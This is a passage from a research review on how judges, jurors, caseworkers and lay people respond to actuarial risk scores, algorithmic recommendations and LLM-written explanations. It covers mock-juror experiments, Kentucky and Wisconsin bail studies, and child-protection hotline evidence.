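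In real courts, the current charge may distort judgment in a similar way, although it is somewhat informative. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm. The judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious.

### Case details against actuarial estimates

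Researchers have tested case details alongside actuarial estimates, which are risk scores for violence or sexual reoffending calculated from past cases. In *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005) gave 60 experienced forensic clinicians the histories of two patients, one with a relatively high risk of violence and one with a relatively low risk. They varied the case information and whether it came with a statement of how likely violence was. The clinicians then chose how secure a placement each patient needed.

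The clinicians distinguished best between the two patients when they had a summary that gave the probability of violence. Without one, they tended to be cautious or declined to decide. This suggests that experienced clinicians struggle to judge a patient's risk from the history alone. However, Hilton and colleagues counted a decision as good if it put the higher-risk patient under more security, so a clinician who simply followed the estimate would do well by definition. With only two patients and 60 clinicians spread over several versions, the experiment is too small to measure the benefit precisely.

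In *‘He seems odd’*, Kamorowski, Ask and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of details that research has not linked to sexual reoffending. Their 427 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, acted as jurors in a hearing on whether to confine John Smith as a sexually violent predator after his prison sentence. Everyone read that he was 45, had served five years for raping a woman he knew, and had one earlier conviction, for a bar fight at 18. In one version, he had managed a bank for 20 years, and his neighbors called him "a nice guy". In the other, he had worked as a janitor for two months, and some neighbors called him "odd". The versions also differed in whether the victim and the public thought his sentence was fair.

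Participants estimated the risk of another sexual offense at 40.9% on average for the bank manager and 55.1% for the janitor. They then read a report on the offender's Static-99R score, which put him at medium risk, in a group with a five-year reoffending rate of 7.0% to 8.8%. Their average estimates fell to 23.2% for the bank manager and 27.9% for the janitor, and the difference between the two was no longer significant.

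Kamorowski and colleagues see this as tentative evidence that a written score can counteract bias. However, the remaining gap of 4.7 points has a margin of error of about the same size, so the score may have weakened the effect of the irrelevant details without removing it. The score also did not replace participants' own views, since 63% still gave a higher estimate than the one in the report.

The order of events probably increased the score's influence. Participants estimated the risk, read the report and estimated the risk again, so the score was hard to overlook. In experiments on the story model, people who gave a judgment after each block of evidence adjusted it bit by bit, while those who judged once at the end relied on a story. Real jurors hear the score during a long hearing and give one verdict at the end, so they might use it less.

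Details can make a person seem less dangerous. Before reading about Smith, participants estimated on average a 66.3% chance that someone convicted of a sexual offense would commit another, although studies find rates of 5% to 15%. They judged Smith to be less dangerous than their estimate implied, whichever version of the case they read. Perhaps the general question made them think of someone worse. Their initial estimate was so high that even the unflattering version moved them toward the rates found in studies.

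### When an expert adjusts the score

Experts who testify about risk often change an actuarial estimate to reflect their own view of the person. Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*, tested how this affects jurors. Their 362 participants read about a man finishing a ten-year sentence for molesting his three-year-old daughter and four-year-old stepdaughter. A psychologist gave the man's risk category on the Static-99 (an earlier version of the same tool), a clinical opinion, both, or neither. The clinical opinion considered the same risk factors as the Static-99, and the psychologist gave no reason for agreeing or disagreeing with the Static-99 result. The table gives the share of participants who voted to confine the man.

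| Psychologist's opinion | No Static-99 result | Static-99: low risk | Static-99: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Low risk | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| High risk | 87% | 85% | 92% |

When the Static-99 indicated low risk, a psychologist's disagreement raised the share voting for confinement from 59% to 85%. When it indicated high risk, disagreement lowered the share only from 92% to 88%, which was not a significant change.

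Scurich and Krauss suspect motivated reasoning, in which people accept or reject evidence based on whether it supports the outcome they want. Participants who voted for confinement rated the risk assessment as more acceptable when it indicated high risk, while those who voted for release rated high and low assessments about the same. The story model is also consistent with this pattern, since a low score is hard to reconcile with a story about a man who abused two small children. But participants gave these ratings after voting, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

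A simpler explanation for the lopsided effect is that participants discarded both assessments when they contradicted each other and went back to the facts of the crime. In those cases 85% or 88% voted for confinement, close to the 89% who did so with no assessment at all. The upward adjustment would then have worked by cancelling a reassuring score, while the downward adjustment would have made little difference by cancelling an alarming one, because most participants would have confined the man anyway. If so, a downward adjustment might work in a case where jurors are less sure from the start. Each version had only about 40 readers, too few to decide between the explanations.

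The finding matters because experts in real cases seem to adjust risk estimates mostly upwards. In the published appeals that Scurich and Krauss reviewed, experts almost always adjusted the estimate, and always upwards, though these appeals are a small and possibly unusual share of all cases. Scurich and Krauss also quote a 2012 North Dakota case in which the court found one expert more persuasive than another because he had used more than the actuarial instruments.

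*Years of Predicting Dangerously*, a review of five studies of sexual reoffending, concludes that adjusting an actuarial result does not increase accuracy and often reduces it. A fuller story about the person can therefore make an expert more convincing but less accurate.

### Stories written by language models

A computer system can also write the story. It usually starts with SHAP, a technique that calculates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. The system then gives the largest contributions to a language model, which turns them into a few paragraphs. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes these narratives from descriptions. A description puts the numbers into sentences, such as "absences raised the predicted chance of failing", while a narrative adds cause and effect, for example by saying that the student fell behind because he kept missing class.

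Those added causes may be wrong. SHAP shows how an input affected the prediction, but not what happened in the person's life. As *How good is my story?* (2024) notes, a language model may add assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP values.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced such narratives, which they called XAIstories, and used GPT-4 to write them. In one survey, 66 lay people read stories about AI predictions and judged them convincing 93.2% of the time. These participants saw no SHAP values and only answered yes or no, so the result doesn't show a preference for stories over raw explanations, though other researchers have cited it as one. In a later survey of 68 people, 79% found the stories easier to interpret than SHAP charts.

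The stories also helped people understand the model. In that later survey, participants played bank employees and answered questions about predictions of creditworthiness. With a story, 83.8% picked the best summary of why the model had rated an applicant as it did, compared with 33.8% with a chart. But when participants made their own credit decision, 44.1% agreed with the model whether the explanation was a story or a chart.

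Data scientists were less impressed. They found the stories convincing 77.8% of the time, but only 38.9% said the stories made them more confident that they understood the prediction. Five objected that the stories relied on assumptions that might be false, and one called this "postulating beyond the facts". A sample story that Martens and colleagues print wrongly places a loan applicant in "their own house", although the record lists his housing as rented. The mistake is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph, and a loan officer who believed it would think the applicant more secure than he was.

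### More reliance without more accuracy

People can find a story convincing and still make no better decisions with it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether adults in census data earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether students would pass a course. Neither task used a risk score, although predicting that a student will fail is fairly close to assessing risk.

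Each participant saw a table of facts about a person and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw nothing else, while the other three also read an explanation from the model, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. Participants each made 20 predictions, rated their confidence and learned after each prediction whether they had been right. The AI was right about 72% to 76% of the time on the income task and 67% to 69% on the student task.

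Marusich and colleagues found that accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although they had expected persuasive explanations to reduce it. The match between people's confidence and their accuracy did not differ significantly either. Reliance, meaning how often participants followed the AI, was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The team had expected persuasive explanations to increase reliance too, but that increase fell just short of significance. Reliance seemed to taper off when the explanations were extremely persuasive, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

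Participants followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so following it more did not help them, as it normally should when people are less accurate than the AI. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow 90% of its correct predictions and 70% of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so they are right 72% of the time (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%). If an explanation leads them to follow 93% of the correct predictions and 77% of the wrong ones, they are still right 72% of the time.

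The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because Marusich and colleagues separated right and wrong predictions only in an exploratory analysis. They also found that 30% of participants who saw only the prediction did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive explanations. That difference could be due to chance. The result still matters for professionals who, like the radiologists described earlier, give AI too little weight. A narrative might persuade them to rely on the AI more, but they would benefit only if they could still recognize the AI's mistakes.

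### When readers can check an explanation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern using factual questions instead of predictions. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

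| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

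Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The story model would predict this difference, because a contradiction makes a story less coherent. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect the particular questions.

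Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. People who click may be more careful, so the links may account for only part of the difference.

Explanations can help a lot when readers have everything they need to check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who saw an AI's answer with its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, those who saw the explanation were right 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer.

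The LSAT tests reasoning, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation against the question. A judge who reads an explanation of a risk score can check some of it, such as whether the defendant has two earlier convictions, but nothing in the file shows whether the defendant will be arrested again. An explanation might help a judge catch a mistake in the record, but it might also make a wrong forecast more convincing when the record is correct.

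## Natural experiments and trials in courts and child protection

Judges and child-protection workers have more at stake than most participants in experiments, but researchers can seldom change the advice on real cases to see what happens. They often have to wait for a natural experiment, in which an event such as a new law or a software fault changes the advice in some cases but not others.

### A recommendation added to an unchanged score

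Courts usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so a change in decisions could come from either. Kentucky introduced them separately. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 bail decisions from the state to isolate the recommendation's effect.

Kentucky calculated risk scores the same way from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

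*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the points for each question. Suppose a man already has a case pending (seven points), a misdemeanor conviction (two), a history of drug abuse (two), a serious felony charge (one) and no verified means of support (one). His total is 13, so the judge hears "moderate". If he had also once missed court over a traffic charge, he would have 14 points, and the judge would hear "high".

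A law that took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. Judges who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk".

The legislature recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32%. To match their existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4.

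If recommendations affect judges only by giving them information about risk, this recommendation should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level. If recommendations also make some mistakes less damaging for the judge, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no change for high-risk defendants.

### How large the effect was

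Albright's first method, difference-in-differences, compares how bail changed for the two groups. Anything that affected all defendants in June 2011 should also show up among high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, so Albright subtracted their change from that of the others. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants, a relative increase of about 50%.

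The second method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares only defendants close to the cut-off, because people with 13 and 14 points are nearly equally risky. After the law, being just below the cut-off raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Not all of this increase is due to the recommendation, because the label also changes from "high" to "moderate" at the cut-off, and people just above it more often have a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

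That estimate may still be too high. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a label they had not heard before. To estimate how common this was, Albright compared cases on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The rates of lenient bail on the two sides differed by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label has the same effect on every judge who hears it, judges were already using it in 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

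Part of the 6.2 points may therefore come from the other 20% of cases. At the upper cut-off, the label's full effect can be at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, so those cases can account for at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%.

This correction applies to defendants near the cut-off. Albright could not correct the 50% figure for the whole group in the same way, so she looked separately at people with a misdemeanor charge and no risk points. In this group, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is probably the most persuasive result in the study, because judges hardly needed the recommendation to see that these defendants were low-risk.

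Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise, and the 30–40% range does not include that uncertainty. The law was also about 150 pages long and made other changes, such as having police issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Albright left those offenses out, but another part of the law could have affected low- and moderate-risk defendants in particular.

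### Less blame or a new reference point

Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the blame that judges expected. Fear of blame pushes judges towards money bail, because only a release can visibly go wrong. If the legislature has recommended leniency, judges can point to that recommendation when a release goes badly. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

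Loss aversion would have the same effect if the recommendation became the judge's reference point, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Loss aversion should also make judges harsher after harsh advice, but Kentucky never recommended money bail, so researchers cannot use its data to separate the two explanations.

Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, which had the authority to decide how much risk the state should accept. If so, the same advice from a software company might have had less effect. In an undated abstract of the study, Albright says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which is consistent with any of these explanations.

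Albright mentions two studies from other settings. Hausman found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many people after it removed release recommendations from its system, though the system's risk predictions changed at the same time. Almog and colleagues studied tennis umpires, for whom a mistake is worse when an electronic review can publicly overrule them.

Elections offer a better test of whether fear of blame influences judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Fear of blame would rise before an election and fall after it, but there is no obvious reason for loss aversion to do so.

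Judges may have been using the advice as cover, but they may also have become harsher before the election, in which case they would have detained more high-risk defendants even without the advice. Pretrial misconduct (new arrests and missed court dates) barely changed, so public scrutiny did not lead judges to use the advice more effectively.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The selective labels problem described earlier makes it harder to find out whether judges override the right recommendations. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) are arrested again. An algorithm would have released 70 of the same people, plus 10 whom the judge jailed. If 9 of the shared 70 are arrested again, and anywhere from none to all of the other 10 would have been, the algorithm's rate is between 11% (9 of 80) and 24% (19 of 80). The judge's 15% falls within that range, so the court's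 records cannot show whether the algorithm would have done better.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which used 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city. Under the most extreme assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could range from 0% to 98%.

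They narrowed this range using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work in shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of chance. Some judges release a little over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. If one judge released everyone with a low score, that judge's cases would show how often low-scoring people misbehave, including those whom stricter judges would jail.

Few judges release everyone, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different score cut-offs to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm chose whom to release.

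The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. This separates two reasons a judge might override a recommendation. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking of defendants but prefers to release more of them would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. A judge who disagrees about which defendants are dangerous would have a lower rate if right and a higher rate if wrong.

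### Most judges override the wrong cases

The 62 judges in the study saw a report with two scores, a recommendation and some facts that the algorithm ignores, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They usually decided based on the report, before the hearing. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

The recommendations did seem to influence them. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice switched from release to detain. But the main score on the report also rose from 5 to 6 there, so, unlike in Kentucky, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop the recommendation caused.

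Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random, though this figure has a margin of error of about 28 points.

Judges may have been jailing safer people than they released. Among the 83% of defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The estimated rate if they had released everyone is 14.7%. Together these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. However, the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance.

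Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges did worse than the algorithm because they had a different goal. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might care more about violence than about missed court dates. When each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Defendants were also grouped by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse.

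The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify these judges individually, so they compared two groups. The stronger group contained every judge whose chance of being better than the algorithm was above about one in ten, so it probably included some who were no better.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores, and they treated its inputs in much the same way. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

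The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm does not have. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct particularly well. They also set money bail more often, whereas the stronger judges more often required supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker group gave more weight to race, while the stronger group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

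Recent events also affected the judges. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on an earlier charge, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The drop was 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released did not clearly decrease, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

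The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points after such a case, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups is not quite large enough to rule out chance.

Angelova and colleagues think a vivid crime comes to mind easily and makes the next defendant seem more dangerous. Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain the reaction, because such a crime draws attention to lenient judges. The decisions alone cannot show whether the judges perceived more risk or tolerated less risk.

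### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by randomly choosing the cases in which the decision-maker sees a score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this with the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. They describe it as the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout of them, with a recommendation, only if the case number was even. The first year produced 1,891 cases, 948 with the printout and 943 without.

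The printout had almost no effect on the total amount of cash bail. Judges released 705 people without cash bail in each group. But Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, found that decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it.

| Recommendation | Cash bail, printout withheld | Cash bail, printout shown |
|---|---|---|
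| No cash bail | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges seem to have become more lenient when the recommendation was lenient and harsher when it was harsh, and the two changes cancelled out. The change after lenient recommendations could have been due to chance, but the change after harsh ones probably was not. Loss aversion could explain this pattern, but a simpler explanation also fits: judges learned something from the scores, which were on the same printout.

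Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the judges made fewer mistakes. A mistake here means releasing someone without cash bail who goes on to misbehave, or setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. The second kind is invisible, but the randomization provides a way around this. The share of people who needlessly face cash bail equals the share of all defendants who would behave well if released without it, minus the share who are released without it and do behave well. The first of these should be the same in both groups, because chance decided who was in which. It therefore drops out when one group is subtracted from the other:

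change in mistakes = change in (released and misbehaved) − change in (released and behaved well).

Both terms on the right can be observed in court records. In Imai and colleagues' counts, the share of defendants who were released without cash bail and then committed a new crime was 1.07 points lower with the printout, and the share who were released and did not was 0.67 points higher. The rate of mistakes therefore fell by 1.74 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistakes, but with 1,891 cases the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

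They also found that following every recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the judges made, with or without the printout. This was clear for missed court dates and for violent crime. It need not contradict the finding that an algorithm did better than 90% of judges, because Angelova and colleagues compared the algorithm and the judge at the same release rate. In Wisconsin, the system recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%. Only about 6% of defendants had a new violent charge, so a stricter policy was bound to add many needless bail orders, however well the scores ranked people. The Wisconsin result may be due more to where the county set its cut-offs than to the accuracy of the scores.

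Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the printout made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, although the scores do not use gender. An overall effect near zero could hide such differences.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what officials do when the score is wrong. Workers at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If any child in the report has a foster-care score of 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

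The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the system calculated some scores as if parts of a family's record did not exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, and found that most were the same or close.

Workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a revised version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that workers correctly overrode the tool in most of these cases. In particular, they identified children whose risk the score had understated. Workers showed a slight automation bias where overriding required approval, which suggests that even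 a small obstacle can make people defer more. Their decisions also had smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced.

This is the most encouraging evidence for human oversight so far, but workers may not have noticed any errors. Suppose a worker reads the file and thinks a case deserves an 18, the correct score, but the fault makes the screen show 10. Giving both numbers equal weight, the worker arrives at 14. If the worker investigates anything above 12, they would investigate this case and seem to have caught the mistake. In Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment, people who saw altered COMPAS scores also seemed to give them partial weight.

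Children would benefit either way, but only because the workers had heard the call and could look at the family's records, which the faulty calculation had partly missed. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually had little information beyond the report. The studies also use different standards. In Allegheny County, an override counts as correct if it agrees with the corrected score, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared judges' decisions with what defendants actually did. If the corrected score was also a poor guide to a child's safety, a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right.

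Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied Maryland cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended under the state's guidelines. Albright reports that errors in both directions affected the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to go along with mistakes that made recommended sentences for violent crimes too short, and to discount recommendations that were too long. The lenient recommendations may have protected judges from blame for leniency, as Albright suggests happened in Kentucky, or judges may have thought the shorter sentences fairer.

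### Are the effects modest?

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and note that judges often override the scores. Albright's result looks much larger, but it is easier to reconcile with their conclusion than it seems.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. Near the cut-off in Kentucky, a 30–40% increase is only 5 or 6 defendants in every 100, because so few had been getting lenient bail. For low- and moderate-risk defendants as a whole, the rate rose 15 points, from 31% to about 46%. Judges were still overriding the recommendation more than half the time, so a recommendation can strongly influence judges even if they usually reject it.

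The size of the effect also depends on which outcome researchers count. Albright counts release without money bail, but some defendants pay the bail and go home anyway. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky who were free before trial rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The Kentucky law's effect therefore looks large when measured by judges' bail decisions, but small when measured by how many defendants were free before trial.

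Sentencing reforms have also disappointed people. Fogliato and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of risk assessment at sentencing in Virginia, among others, for the finding that real tools rarely produce the large falls in imprisonment that simulations predicted. The usual explanation is that some judges follow the advice much more than others. Albright also cites the Virginia study as evidence that judges' response to an algorithm can depend on the defendant's age. This may be because youth raises a defendant's risk score, but many people think young defendants deserve lighter sentences. Unlike the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, sentencing judges may consider what a defendant deserves, so they are not necessarily wrong to ignore the score.

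Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion also has limits. They chose studies through targeted searches and citations instead of a systematic search, and most of the research is American. Many of the studies examine scores and recommendations together. A small average effect can also hide larger effects in opposite directions, as the Wisconsin trial shows.

Frequent overrides do not show that judges are free of automation bias either. A judge could reject half of all recommendations and still follow the wrong ones. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed decisions about people with no risk factors, although it gave judges almost no information about them. Whether this made the decisions worse depends on what those defendants did after release, but Albright's estimates cover only the bail that judges set. If fear of blame had been making judges harsher than the public wanted, the recommendation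 may have improved their decisions without making their predictions more accurate.

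## Recorded meetings and interviews: the reasons people give

Records of decisions show how often officials depart from a risk score, but not why. For example, they don't show whether the hotline workers in Allegheny County who resisted wrong scores had noticed the errors. To learn officials' reasons, researchers have to record them at work or interview them.

### A score that arrives after the discussion

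*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the researchers could transcribe 41, covering 207 reports.

The county was testing a new risk score by showing it to randomly chosen teams. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers, the trial began in February 2019 and lasted a year. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. The tool used 460 facts from child welfare and public benefits records, but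 not the new report or the parents' criminal records.

Each team went through the family's history and the new report, then discussed the case and reached a view. The teams with access to the score looked it up only after that. A report took about 12 minutes on average.

When the score matched the team's view, the workers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never heard anyone question such a score.

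Mid-range scores frustrated the workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless. After a long discussion of a difficult report, one team looked up the score, found an 8, and felt that it didn't help. An 8 meant the child had less than a 5% chance of removal. The screen showed this percentage beside the score, but the workers discussed only the score. They seem to have read 8 out of 20 as "medium", although the percentage showed that the risk was low.

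Even a truly average score is informative unless the team already thought the risk was average. Suppose a team puts a child's chance of removal at 30%, and the score implies 8%. Unless the team thinks the score is worthless, it should lower its estimate.

### How the teams explained disagreement

The workers talked most about the score when it surprised them. They then looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. Eiermann and colleagues sort the workers' explanations into three groups.

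Workers seem to have complained most often that the tool relied too much on a family's past. They thought it gave low scores to families with no history and high scores to families with a long one, however serious the new allegation was. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

Workers also thought the tool gave some facts too much weight, especially alcohol. In one report, the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team considered the score too high and attributed this to the parents' drinking.

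Finally, workers said that the tool lacked context they had, such as whether a report came from a doctor or from a parent in the middle of a divorce. One team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. Four times, workers justified dismissing a report by pointing out that the family already had a social worker or a referral to a counselor.

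Some of these explanations were wrong about which data the tool used. One worker guessed that a score was low because the only thing on record was a drunk-driving charge, and another thought that a family's criminal history had raised its score. The tool had access to neither the charge nor the criminal history. The workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the score came from.

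Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed a decision. In the first, a team had decided to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker reconsidered some cuts on the child that might have come from scratching, and the team changed its mind. In the second, a team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable, so the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. In both cases, the high score led workers to reconsider something they had left unresolved, and they became more cautious.

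The researchers also found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions. Each extra point was associated with about 2% lower odds of an investigation, but the estimate is so imprecise that the odds at a score of 15 could have been more than 60% lower or almost 80% higher than at a score of 5.

The test cannot show whether the scores changed workers' minds, though Eiermann and colleagues take the result as confirmation that they did not. If the teams and the tool had both been good at spotting the same danger, families with high scores would have been investigated more often even if nobody had looked at the scores. The result suggests that the teams were sorting families by something that had little to do with the tool's ranking. That could be the content of the new report, which the tool ignored, or noise.

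### The wider trials

The transcripts come from a larger randomized trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), whose effects Eiermann and colleagues describe as modest. Workers who could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. So the score did not make workers more cautious at every level of risk, whereas the one in Green and Chen's loan experiment seemed to.

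Eiermann and colleagues suggest that high scores made workers worry more about false negatives. Workers may also have believed the high scores. The transcripts contain one hint that workers feared blame: one team worried that the score would lead a supervisor to overturn its decision to dismiss a report.

A trial in Northampton County, reported in Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 referrals over 14 months and also found that scores mattered most at the top of the scale. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, while little changed for the rest. These supervisors received the score alongside the case records. The Douglas County teams had made up their minds before they saw the score, which may have made them less likely to change their decisions.

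### When judges use a score and when they ignore it

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. The judges used risk scores in some situations and set them aside in others.

Judges relied on scores most when they were short of time. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and some judges got the file only as the clerk called the case. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he normally wants to know why a score is high before he accepts it, but that he turns straight to the number if he has just run into court without preparing. This is worrying for human oversight, because a judge in a hurry is the least able to notice a wrong score.

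Like the caseworkers, Judge Williams found scores most useful when they were very high or very low. Judge Miller advised colleagues to follow the tool for defendants they already planned to release without bail, and to feel free to depart from it otherwise. A judge who follows this advice uses the score mainly as confirmation, as the Dutch police officers did.

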